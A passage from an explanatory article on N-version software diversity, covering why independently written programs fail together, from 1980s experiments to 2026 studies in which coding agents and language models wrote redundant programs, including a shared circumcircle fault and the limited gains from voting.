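where Pa and Pb are the probabilities that each fault causes a failure and Pab is the probability that both do so on the same input. If the failures are independent, D is 1. If D is 100, coincident failures are a hundred times as common as the independence baseline.

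The measured values lay far from 1 in both directions. Some pairs of faults never caused failures together. These faults affected similar yes-or-no functions, but one fault could only turn a correct "no" into "yes", while the other could only turn a correct "yes" into "no". Whenever one program was wrong, the other was right. This is a real example of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's theory allows.

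Most of the high D values came from shared misunderstandings of the requirements. But some groups of fault pairs also had almost the same high D, although the faults had little in common and involved different input data. Bishop and his colleagues eventually traced this pattern to error masking, in which later steps of a calculation hide an earlier mistake.

Suppose a reactor must shut down if any one of many conditions is true, which programmers call an OR. One program sometimes reports high temperature when the temperature is normal, and another makes the same kind of mistake about pressure. If some other condition is true, both programs correctly shut the reactor down, which hides both mistakes. The mistakes show only when every condition is false.

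Let P0 be the probability that all the conditions are false, and suppose that on such inputs the two programs make their internal mistakes independently, with probabilities a and b. The first program then fails with probability a·P0 and the second with probability b·P0. Both fail with probability a·b·P0, so

D = (a·b·P0)/(a·P0 × b·P0) = 1/P0.

If all the conditions are false on 1% of inputs, D is 100. The rates a and b cancel out, which explains why such different faults had almost the same D. The arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but here the pattern comes from the task, so two programmers with nothing in common would still produce programs that fail together. Other operations can have the same effect, such as an AND of several conditions or taking the largest of several numbers.

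The launch interceptor program from the 1986 experiment contains many ORs. Its first condition, for example, can depend on up to 99 pairs of consecutive radar points, and a program that misjudges one pair still gets the condition right if another pair is far enough apart. Bishop cites an analysis in which this kind of masking could produce dependency factors from ten to about a hundred, and suggests that the program may be close to a worst case. Averaged over all pairs of the 27 versions, coincident failures were about 36 times as common as expected under independence. That is within the range Bishop cites, though the versions' shared faults must have contributed too.

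But masking can't fully explain coincident failures. The NASA and flight-control programs consist mainly of arithmetic, which hides few errors, and their versions still failed together. Shared faults were the main cause at NASA, but Bishop also describes two different faults in the module that decides which sensors to trust. Both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so they produced bursts of coincident failures.

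The Hong Kong programs came much closer to failing independently. Only four of the 34 failed on any of 100,000 random inputs, and only two pairs failed together. The failure counts that Cai and colleagues published give a D of about 3 for one pair and 0.9 for the other, which is roughly what chance would produce. Both pairs included the same poorly written program, in which the students had typed in intermediate results for a particular test instead of calculating them.

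### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that developing several versions may be the best use of a budget, even if the versions often fail together. Boeing had chosen to develop one exceptionally good software channel for its 777, while Airbus had at least partly chosen several less good ones. Hatton compared the two policies using data from existing systems and concluded that several versions were significantly better and that their advantage would probably grow. By the 1986 figures, a developer who could afford three programs would have to make a single program nineteen times better than average to match the average group of three.

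Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that diverse software was more reliable than a single version in the known experiments, but only "on average". Voting can be worse than using the best version alone. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, tested the NASA programs as they were before certification, when some failed on fewer than 1% of inputs and others on about 60%. When the versions in a group differed this much, the best one did better than every voting scheme, but a developer has to know which one is best to benefit from this.

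Bishop's calculation shows extra versions helping most when each is already good, which suggests that diversity is not simply an alternative to quality. Suppose that each version has no faults with probability p, and assume pessimistically that any two faulty versions will outvote the third. Three versions are then safe with probability p²(3 − 2p). If p is 50%, the extra versions make no difference. If p is 90%, the risk is over three times lower than with one version, and if p is 99%, it is over thirty times lower.

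All these experiments involved a few dozen programs at most. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used more than 2.5 million programs, written for over 1,500 problems on the Online Judge, a programming contest website that marks solutions automatically. For reliable programs, a pair that fails only when both programs fail was on average about a hundred times as reliable as a single program. This is far below the gain that independent failures would give. If each program fails on 1 input in 10,000, a hundredfold gain means that both fail on 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 million under independence. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Pairing programs written in different languages improved reliability further, but the improvement was small among C, C++ and Pascal.

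## Forty-eight versions of the same program written by coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues published a repeat of the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of the students. The agents wrote the launch interceptor program from the original specification, and the versions that passed an acceptance test ran on a million random inputs. Ron and colleagues concluded that the versions do not fail independently but voting among them is still useful. Their evidence against independence is strong, but their case for voting is weaker because most of the measured benefit came from outvoting a single bad program.

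### The agents and their task

Ron and colleagues ran 23 models in five harnesses and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 configurations of harness, model and language had one attempt.

| Harness | Models | Attempts | Versions admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 13 |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.4 and its mini version, GPT-5.2, and the Codex variants of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.2 | 15 | 11 |
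| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (both previews), 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 8 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus, three Qwen 3.5 models, two Gemma 4 models | 18 | 10 |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 and 2 | 6 | 6 |

Every agent received the 1986 specification word for word, along with a function that compares numbers to six digits, fifteen inputs with their correct answers, and a short instruction about what to deliver. The instruction did not suggest an algorithm or outline the code.

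Ron and colleagues wrote a new oracle in Python instead of using the gold program of 1986, and checked it with 82 small tests that covered the known boundary cases of the fifteen conditions. As in 1986, a version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the oracle's. Twenty-seven versions matched the oracle on every value for all one million inputs. This agreement is better evidence that the oracle is correct than the 82 tests are, though the oracle and all 27 versions could share a misreading.

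A version had to be right on 200 random inputs to enter the experiment, and 48 of the 69 were. Of the 21 rejected versions, twelve were not the program the agent had been asked for, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The acceptance test therefore mostly measured whether an agent could deliver the requested program and get it to run. Python programs passed most often (18 of 23), followed by Rust (17) and Pascal (13). Derek Jones, who discusses the experiment in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, notes that the agents had no opportunity to fix a rejected program.

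### Which versions failed together

Of the 48 versions, 27 matched the oracle on every input. The worst of the other 21 failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs. If the versions failed independently, the expected number would be 115.36. The difference gives z = 29.20 on the 1986 test, which is far too large to be due to chance.

To find out which versions failed together, Ron and colleagues calculated a correlation, φ, for every pair. If Pa and Pb are the failure rates of two versions, and Pab is the rate at which both fail on the same input, then

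φ = (Pab − Pa·Pb)/√(Pa(1 − Pa)·Pb(1 − Pb)).

The numerator is the actual rate of coincident failures minus the independence baseline, so φ is 0 if the two versions fail independently. The denominator scales the result so that φ is 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. If either version never fails, the denominator is zero and φ is undefined.

The 48 versions form 761 pairs in which the two versions are written in different languages. In 615 of these pairs, at least one version never failed, so φ can be calculated only for the other 146. In 81 of those, more than half, φ was exactly 1, meaning that both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Another 40 pairs had a φ of zero or just below, which at such low failure rates means that the two versions rarely or never failed together.

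φ can be low even when two versions' failures overlap heavily. If one version fails on 419 inputs and another fails on 10,469, including all of those 419, the better version never fails alone. φ is still only 0.20, because the worse version mostly fails on inputs that the better one handles correctly.

The following breakdown fits the totals that Ron and colleagues published, reproducing the mean failure count, the independence baseline and the number of pairs with a φ of 1.

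| Versions | Failures per version | Inputs on which they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 419 | The same 419 inputs |
| 1 | About 970 | Those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | 10,469 | Those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 2 | 10 | The same ten inputs, on which no other version fails |
| 1 | About 434 | Inputs on which no other version fails |

Eighteen of the 48 versions therefore fail on the same 419 inputs. The sixteen that fail on no other inputs are four Pascal, four Python and eight Rust programs. They form 4 × 4 + 4 × 8 + 4 × 8 = 80 cross-language pairs, and the two versions with ten failures each form the 81st.

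Changing the harness helped slightly more than changing the language. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 34 of the 52 from the same harness had a φ of 1, compared with 87 of the 158 from different harnesses. Codex differed most from the other harnesses, as none of its eleven versions, all written by GPT-5 models, ever failed. If the 21 faulty programs had been distributed at random among the 48, the chance of finding none among those eleven would be about 1 in 1,700. The fault behind the 419 inputs was common, but some models seem to have been much less prone to it than others.

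### Why the excess looks small

Coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as the baseline, but this ratio understates how strongly the versions depend on one another. The worst version fails so often that its failures would coincide with those of other versions fairly often by chance, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the baseline. Without it, the baseline would be about 31, but there would still be 429 coincident failures, about fourteen times as many as expected. In addition, an input on which eighteen versions fail counts the same as one on which only two fail.

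The same arithmetic explains why the excess differs between the three languages. Within each language, two or more versions failed together on 419 inputs. The baseline was 2.70 for Pascal, 4.91 for Rust and 23.97 for Python, so the excess ranged from 155 times for Pascal down to 17.5 times for Python. The Python baseline is high only because the worst version is a Python program, so the smaller excess doesn't show that Python programs fail more independently. In Shape of Code, Jones gives somewhat different counts, such as 424 coincident failures among the Python versions against 57 expected. He also finds far more coincident failures than chance would produce, and sees no significant difference between the languages.

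### The circle through three points

The failing Rust programs went wrong only on conditions 9 and 14. The other versions in the group of sixteen failed on exactly the same inputs, so errors on these two conditions must account for 419 of the 429 coincident failures.

Condition 9 holds if three radar points, chosen by skipping a set number of points between them, do not fit in a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 requires this and also that three such points do fit in a circle of another radius. Both conditions depend on the size of the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

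The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees. If one angle is greater, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it.

The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) form a wide, flat triangle. The circle through all three has its centre at (2, −3.75) and a radius of 4.25. But a circle around (2, 0) with a radius of 2 passes through the first two points and contains the third, so the points fit if the radius limit is 3. A faulty program compares 4.25 with 3 and reports that they don't fit. It gives the same wrong answer for any limit from 2 up to 4.25, and the range widens as the triangle gets flatter. With the third point at (2, 0.1), the circumcircle has a radius of about 20, while the smallest circle still has a radius of 2.

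Ron and colleagues give an example from a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program first checks that no two of the points are farther apart than the diameter of the permitted circle, and then checks that the circumcircle is small enough. For a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, the first check is sufficient, but the program overrides its correct result with the second.

This also explains how programs in three languages could fail on exactly the same inputs. The formula for a circumcircle gives the same result in any language, so programs that misuse it in the same way will be wrong on the same triangles. In 1986, by contrast, a fault that two students shared caused far more failures in one program than in the other, because the algorithms around it differed. A φ of 1 requires that neither version have another fault that makes it fail alone, so it partly reflects how good these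 programs otherwise were and isn't evidence that one copied another.

Ordinary testing would usually miss the fault. It causes a failure on only about 1 input in 2,400, so a program with the fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A tester would need about 11,000 random inputs to be 99% sure of triggering a failure. The worst version, with its 1% failure rate, had only about a 12% chance of being admitted. A single test with a flat triangle could expose the fault if the tester works out the expected answer correctly.

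Condition 2 applies the same geometrical test to consecutive points, yet few versions got it wrong. Some agents may have handled it differently, or error masking may be the reason. Condition 2 can depend on up to 98 groups of three points, and the result for one group can hide a mistake about another. Conditions 9 and 14 skip points, which leaves fewer groups, sometimes only one.

### Whether the specification is to blame

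Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. They have a good case for conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. Three points form two angles at the middle point, one on each side, which add up to 360 degrees. The glossary in the specification, which Knight and Leveson reproduce in full, allows programmers to measure in either direction. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does when comparisons are limited to six digits.

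Some versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger angle, as the glossary permits, while the oracle used the smaller one. The two methods can disagree when numbers are compared to six digits. Suppose that the condition holds if the smaller angle is less than π − 3 radians, which is 0.141593, and that the angle is 0.141591. These numbers differ in the sixth digit, so the condition holds. A program that measures the larger angle must instead check whether it is greater than π + 3. It compares 6.141594 with 6.141593, finds them equal to six digits, and reports that the condition does not hold. Ron and colleagues counted such disagreements as failures, although these programs had followed the specification. The ambiguity is a flaw in a document that Knight and Leveson had taken great care over, but it can explain at most ten of the 429 coincident failures, because the other 419 come from conditions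 9 and 14.

The circle fault, by contrast, comes from a mistake in geometry. Condition 9 requires a program to check whether three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. This wording has only one reading, and it doesn't mention the circle through all three points that some agents calculated. Elsewhere in their paper, Ron and colleagues themselves call that calculation an incorrect shortcut, and their abstract refers to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". A hard requirement can produce shared faults without being badly written. Knight and Leveson likewise didn't attribute any of their students' shared faults to the specification.

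A sentence about the smallest enclosing circle would probably have prevented most of these failures, so the specification might still be the easiest place to fix the problem. But someone would have to know in advance where the agents would go wrong. If the cause were ambiguity, careful editing could remove it before anyone wrote a program. Such editing would not correct a misconception that many models share, and other specifications may expose other misconceptions.

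The remaining faults were mostly ordinary. One version used a wrong formula for the radius in condition 2. In condition 7, a program measured the distance from a point to the segment between two points instead of to the infinite line through them. Others left out the checks for too few points in conditions 8, 12 and 13. Ron and colleagues see the concentration of failures in a few places as consistent with Brilliant and colleagues' 1990 analysis of the students' programs. The resemblance is only partial, because Brilliant and colleagues also found different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, whereas nearly all the coincident failures here come from one mistake that many agents made.

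### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 triples that the 48 versions can form to measure the benefit of voting. The mean number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a triple. Of the triples, 11,844 never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the average triple would have failed on about 0.3 inputs out of the million.

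Almost all of the improvement came from failures that the versions did not share.

| Average failures in a million inputs | Single version | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs where eighteen versions fail | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

A triple fails on the 419 inputs if it includes at least two of the eighteen versions with that fault. The eighteen form 153 pairs, and each pair can be joined by any of the 30 other versions, which gives 4,590 triples. Another 816 triples contain three of the eighteen, bringing the count to 5,406. A further 46 triples contain both of the versions that share ten failures. The total is 5,452, which matches the number of triples that failed at least once.

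The worst version accounts for 56% of all the failures. More than four-fifths of the improvement from voting comes from outvoting it on the 10,050 inputs where it alone fails. If it had failed the acceptance test, single versions would have averaged 173 failures and triples 123, and voting would have cut failures by 29% instead of 66%.

The large number of flawless triples is only a modest improvement over single versions. A developer who picked one of the 48 versions at random would have a 56% chance of getting a program that never failed. Picking three and taking a vote would raise the chance to 68%, but the software would cost three times as much to write and run.

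Voting did protect against a very bad choice. No triple failed on more than 419 inputs, whereas a developer relying on one program might have picked the one that failed on 10,469. The acceptance test had not separated that program from the flawless ones, so the developer would have had no warning. Disagreement among three versions can also reveal an error. In 4,636 of the 5,452 failing triples, one version was right whenever the other two were wrong together, so the disagreement would have been visible even though the vote was wrong. In the other 816, all three versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and a warning is unlikely if they made the same mistake.

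Ron and colleagues say that no earlier study makes as strong a case for using N-version programming with coding agents in practice. That may be true, since few other experiments have tested it, but the benefit in this one is modest when the worst program is excluded. It would have been larger if fewer versions had shared the circle fault. Eighteen of the 48 have it, so a randomly chosen version has a 37.5% chance of failing on one of the 419 inputs, and a triple still has a 31% chance.

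### One specification and one attempt

With a z value of 29.20, these 48 versions clearly fail together on this problem, but the result depends almost entirely on one mistake in geometry. Another specification might lead to no such mistake, or to several. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to other kinds of software, such as long-running services that must remember earlier events.

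Each configuration also produced only one program. A second run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Pascal might have used the right circle. Ron and colleagues accept that another run would probably change the exact counts. More importantly, a single run can't show how often a model makes the mistake. If two models each confuse the circles half the time, replacing one with the other gains nothing over running the first again, but if one model always makes the mistake and another never does, the choice of model matters a great deal. The eleven flawless Codex versions are weak evidence for the second possibility, because they came from five closely related models, most of which wrote the program in more than one language.

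No model appears in more than one harness, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the model and the harness either. The Codex versions may have been flawless because of the GPT models, or because the Codex harness led them to test their work more thoroughly. Running the GPT models in OpenCode, or another company's models in Codex, would help settle this.

### Had the models seen the problem before?

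The launch interceptor problem has been public for forty years, and universities have used it as a programming exercise. John Regehr set it in an embedded systems course at the University of Utah, and wrote that it contained a few wrinkles that most people, himself included, would not get right the first time. KTH in Stockholm, where Ron and Monperrus work, also set it as coursework in *Assignment #1* (2021). *Assignment #1* (2022) required student groups to do the work on GitHub or a similar platform.

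Some solutions are public. One repository, daDevBoat's *Decide*, follows Regehr and Monperrus's 2016 adaptation of the specification. The repository is probably too recent to have influenced most of the models in the experiment, because it requires Java 25, which came out in September 2025. Another, erik-ol's *DECIDE REPORT*, lists the students who wrote each condition, including the two conditions that caused most of the agents' coincident failures. Older solutions and the 1986 paper may well have been in the models' training data.

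Exposure to such programs could have affected the results in two ways. Models that had learned from correct solutions would write better programs than they could for an unfamiliar problem, which might partly explain some of the 27 flawless versions. Models that had learned from the same incorrect solution would repeat its faults. Incorrect coursework could still pass, because KTH's teaching assistants examined only the three main test cases and perhaps a few others, which might not include a flat triangle.

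But a programmer or a model could make the circle fault without having seen any version of the launch interceptor program. The circumcircle is standard school geometry, code for calculating it is easy to find, and a problem involving three points and a circle could bring it to mind. Eight days before Ron and colleagues published their results, Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, made this point more generally while discussing another paper. He recalled the idea that people who learned in similar ways make the same oversights, and suggested that language models might have a similar weakness. He wanted more research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for safety applications.

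Researchers could check for copying by looking for the circle fault in the older student solutions and comparing that code with the agents'. They could also give the agents an unpublished specification that needs the same geometry. If the fault were just as common in the resulting programs, memory of the launch interceptor problem could not be the main cause.

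## Twelve models on 224 programming problems

The coding agents all worked from a single specification, so their results can't show how typical their shared mistake about circles was. *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026) describes a much broader experiment on 224 programming contest problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and voting gave less than half the gain expected from independent failures.

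The twelve models were GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder from Alibaba, and Ministral 3 from Mistral. Each wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, in response to three prompts. One prompt asked for a solution, one told the model to reason step by step first, and an "out-of-the-box" prompt asked for something unconventional. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt produced 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 altogether. The models wrote each program in one go, whereas the coding agents could run and revise theirs.

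### Choosing problems and programs

The team started from PROBE, a collection of 1,651 contest problems, and removed 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy, 255 because their solutions were too short, and six because they allowed several right answers. The programs already in the collection were all written by language models. A problem was too hard if fewer than half of its programs passed a third of the tests, and too easy if more than half passed at least 95%. This is a sensible way to study failures, since we learn little about overlap from programs that are all right or all wrong. But it also means the failure rates don't describe contest problems in general.

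The team then built new tests for the 224 remaining problems. GPT-5 mini, which was not one of the twelve models, wrote scripts to generate inputs and checked that the inputs followed each problem's rules. The correct outputs came from human-written solutions. Each problem ended up with ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The team checked the tests by running them on correct programs into which it had introduced small changes. The tests caught 86.1% of the changes, and some of those they missed did not affect the output.

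The analysis included only programs that passed three basic tests, which excluded 40.8% of them. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed every test and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other. The share of fully correct programs was 80.0% for GPT-OSS, 60.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and less than 30% for the weakest models.

Programs had to pass only three tests to be included, and on average they were right 88% of the time, whereas the agents' versions of the launch interceptor program, which had to pass 200 tests, failed on fewer than 1 input in 2,000. Most of the evidence here therefore concerns code that still needs work. The team also tried other entry rules, including requiring programs to pass up to 90% of all tests, and reached the same main conclusions.

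### Scoring a pair of programs

Suppose that two programs fail Fi and Fj of the same T tests. If their failures are unrelated, they should share

FiFj/T

failures on average. With ten tests and three failures each, that is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9. The score Z is the number of failures they actually share minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce:

Z = (shared failures − FiFj/T)/√(FiFj(T − Fi)(T − Fj)/(T²(T − 1))).

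If both programs fail the same three tests out of ten, the standard deviation is √(3 × 3 × 7 × 7/900) = 0.7, so Z = (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.0. If the programs fail independently, Z averages zero. A negative value means the programs share fewer failures than expected. A program that passes every test has no failures to share, so the calculation leaves it out.

These scores measure something different from the much larger z values of 100.51 and 29.20 in the launch interceptor experiments. Those values came from whole sets of versions and a million inputs, while Z compares two programs on a handful of tests. Z equals √(T − 1) times φ, the correlation that Ron and colleagues calculated for their pairs, so a ten-test score can't exceed 3.0, and dividing it by 3 gives φ.

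A high Z isn't always strong evidence, either. Two programs that fail the same single test out of ten also score 3.0, although they would match by chance one time in ten. For two programs that fail the same three tests, the probability of a chance match is 1 in 120.

On the ordinary tests the mean Z was 2.04, which corresponds to a φ of 0.68. In an average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than the baseline at the 5% level, so the overlap wasn't limited to a few unusual programs. If the failures were independent, no more than about 5% of pairs would be expected to do so.

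On edge cases, the mean Z rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 71.8%. The team concluded that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. That may be right, but most of the rise in Z probably comes from the larger number of tests. With 20.6 tests, the maximum Z is about 4.4, so a mean of 3.39 implies a φ of roughly 0.77. If φ had stayed at 0.68, Z would still have risen to about 3.0.

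### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The model made the most difference of the three things the team varied. Pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary tests and 0.78 lower on edge cases. The gap on edge cases was larger than the extra tests alone would explain.

GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest similarity score of any pair, 0.80 (φ of about 0.27). Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had the highest, 2.40 (φ of about 0.80), even though they come from different companies. The stronger models were generally less similar to the others, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that the weak ones shared. But programs from the same strong model were still similar to one another. On edge cases, GPT-OSS's programs scored 1.47 higher with one another than with those of other models.

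Changing the language had a moderate effect. Pairs of Python programs scored 2.34, while pairs of a Python and a Java program scored 1.88. Switching between C and C++ or between C++ and Rust gained little, as those pairs scored 2.09 and 2.08. The prompt hardly mattered, since pairs that shared a prompt differed by only 0.03 from pairs that didn't. Asking for an unconventional solution slightly reduced the share of fully correct programs, from 40.0% with the plain prompt to 37.8%.

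The team also compared the programs' text and structure using CodeBLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1. C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and those from different models 0.55, so the choice of model affects appearance too. But how alike programs look is a poor predictor of how alike their failures are. Python had the lowest average similarity of the four languages with published averages, at 0.41 compared with 0.58 for C++, yet its programs' failures matched more closely than those in any other language. Much of the variety in Python was superficial, such as different wording for the same steps.

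*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect of programming language. Campos worked on both experiments. The paper covers only three contest problems, but its fourteen models include newer ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini. It counts a pair as failing only when both programs fail. On one problem, among programs that failed on average once in 20,000 tests, a C++ program paired with a Java program was about 44,000 times as reliable as a single program, compared with about 4,800 times for pairs drawn from the whole pool.

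If the programs failed independently, the improvement at that failure rate would be only 20,000 times. A larger improvement probably means that the few faults left in the C++ and Java programs happened to affect different inputs. Almeida and colleagues warn that one remaining type of fault can largely determine the figures for very reliable programs. Language may well matter more among nearly perfect programs than among those that are right 88% of the time. But results from 224 problems are better evidence of what usually happens than an extreme figure from one problem, and they support changing the model first.

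### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

To measure the benefit of voting, the team calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain available under independence that a group of versions actually achieves:

(reliability of the group − reliability of one version)/(reliability if failures were independent − reliability of one version).

Suppose one version is right 88% of the time, three independent versions would reach 96% by majority vote, and three real versions reach 92%. The effectiveness is the real gain of 4 points divided by the 8 points expected from independent versions, or 0.5. A negative value means that voting is less accurate than using a single version.

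| Versions in the group | Effectiveness of triples | Effectiveness of groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of model again mattered most. All twelve models were more effective in triples with other models than in triples with more of their own programs. The differences for language and prompt were statistically significant but smaller. They may be slightly understated, because a triple with two prompts counts as mixed even though two of its versions share a prompt.

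In absolute terms, average reliability rose only slightly, from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Three independent versions with a reliability of 0.88 would reach 0.96, so triples seem to achieve only a quarter of the possible gain. The published figure is higher, probably because the programs were much worse on some problems than on others. Even independent versions gain little from voting when most of them are poor, so the average gain possible under independence is smaller than this simple calculation suggests.

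Groups from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.92 for triples and 0.94 for groups of five, despite their low redundancy effectiveness. This is because the strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so formed more of the single-model groups. Redundancy effectiveness is the better guide to how much diversity helps, but a developer cares about the final reliability, where the quality of the model can matter more than diversity.

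Of the pairs of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in failures and the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for triples and 0.69 for groups of five. By contrast, groups of five from Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen 2.5 Coder were less reliable than single versions, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts when most versions get an input wrong.

GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, and no combination did better. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. The partners must have failed too often on the tests that GPT-OSS also failed, because if failures were independent, adding even two versions that are right only 90% of the time would raise a reliability of 0.98 to about 0.986. A developer who knew which of these twelve models was best would therefore have done better to use it alone, and the team recommends testing the best single model before paying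 for several.

### Different failures with the same cause

Test results show where programs fail but not why, so the team read the code of about 650 partly correct programs. The programs came from fifteen problems: six where failures overlapped most, six where they overlapped least and three in between. For problems with more than 50 faulty programs, the team took three programs with each pattern of failed tests.

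The causes were easy to see where overlap was high. In problem p02818, many programs repeated a step K times when a single calculation would have given the answer, so they ran out of time whenever K was large. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this timeout fault, and the strongest models wrote none. In p04013, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory for local data.

Problem p3685 asks whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on where they lie. Most of the 34 partly correct programs ignored the arrangement of the values and relied on overall properties of the grid, such as its dimensions. Despite this shared root cause, the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, and the problem had low overlap.

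For example, two three-by-three grids can each have five marked squares. In one, the marked squares form a plus sign, and each shares an edge with another. In the other, they occupy the centre and the four corners, and none share an edge. A program that uses only the size of the grid and the number of marked squares must give the same answer for both. A program with a different rule of thumb will be wrong about different grids, even though it makes the same basic mistake. Half of the 34 programs came from two models, the smaller Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

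Campos calls this an "illusion of diversity". The phrase is apt for understanding the models, but voting depends on how often versions fail together, as Knight and Leveson argued. If two programs share a misconception but fail on different grids, then on a grid where one fails, the other and a third, correct program can still outvote it. But ten ordinary tests and some edge cases cover few of the possible grids, and the different rules of thumb might fail together on others.

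Z does not distinguish between a timeout and two programs agreeing on a wrong answer, although a practical system can detect only the timeout. Fifteen problems, twelve of them chosen for extreme scores, cannot show how common shared root causes are across all 224.

### Are some tests just harder?

The formula FiFj/T treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. Differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, could therefore explain much of the measured correlation.

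Suppose that four of ten tests are hard, that every program fails each hard test with probability 0.8, independently of the other programs, and that no program fails the other six. Two programs then share 2.56 failures on average, compared with about 1 if the same failures were spread evenly over the ten tests. The average Z is about 2.1, slightly higher than the 2.04 in the experiment, so unequal difficulty alone could produce the overall result.

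The team acknowledges the problem and says that scoring ordinary tests and edge cases separately partly addresses it. This prevents the difference in difficulty between the two groups from inflating Z, but difficulty also varies within each group. For example, every slow program will pass an edge case with an empty input and fail one with the largest input.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its data are answers to multiple-choice questions, not code, from 72 models on one set of about 14,000 questions and 451 models on another of about 12,000. Baselines that ignored question difficulty implied strong correlations between models. When the baseline also accounted for each question's difficulty, estimated from the models' answers, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

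But correcting for difficulty can also hide shared mistakes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, and correlations emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. A question that all of one company's models get wrong looks hard until another company's model gets it right. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Estimating the difficulty of the contest tests from the same twelve models would treat a misconception common to all of them as difficulty and remove it from the results.

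Because of this objection, a mean Z of 2.04 can't show whether the models learned the same bad habits from their training. The objection doesn't matter for combining their programs, which requires knowing how often they fail together, whatever the reason. The small gains from voting are real even if difficulty fully explains them. The comparison between models also still holds, because a test that is hard for every model raises the scores of same-model and mixed pairs alike. The gap between those scores therefore implies that partly different tests are hard for different models.

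Comparing the wrong answers would help separate the two explanations. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for groups of five models, drawn from 38, on benchmark questions. For questions that all five got wrong, they measured how often all five gave the same wrong answer. Because some wrong answers are especially tempting, they used the other models' wrong answers to calculate the agreement expected by chance on each question. Similarly, two programs might fail the same difficult test with different outputs, which would suggest difficulty, or with the same output, which would point more towards a shared mistake. Z would be the same in both cases.

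### Older models and public problems

None of the twelve models was among the largest available, which the team attributes to cost and the difficulty of keeping up with new releases. The team still considers the results relevant, because developers don't always have access to the best models and the patterns were consistent across the twelve.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures in the experiment. Pairs of the latest models might therefore do better, but the circle fault is a reason not to count on it, since it appeared in programs by newer models from several companies.

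Letting the models test and revise their work might also change the results, especially for crashes and timeouts. Campos describes a related study of 79,456 faulty programs written by six models, in which repeated feedback corrected superficial compilation errors but did not always fix structural faults or runtime errors.

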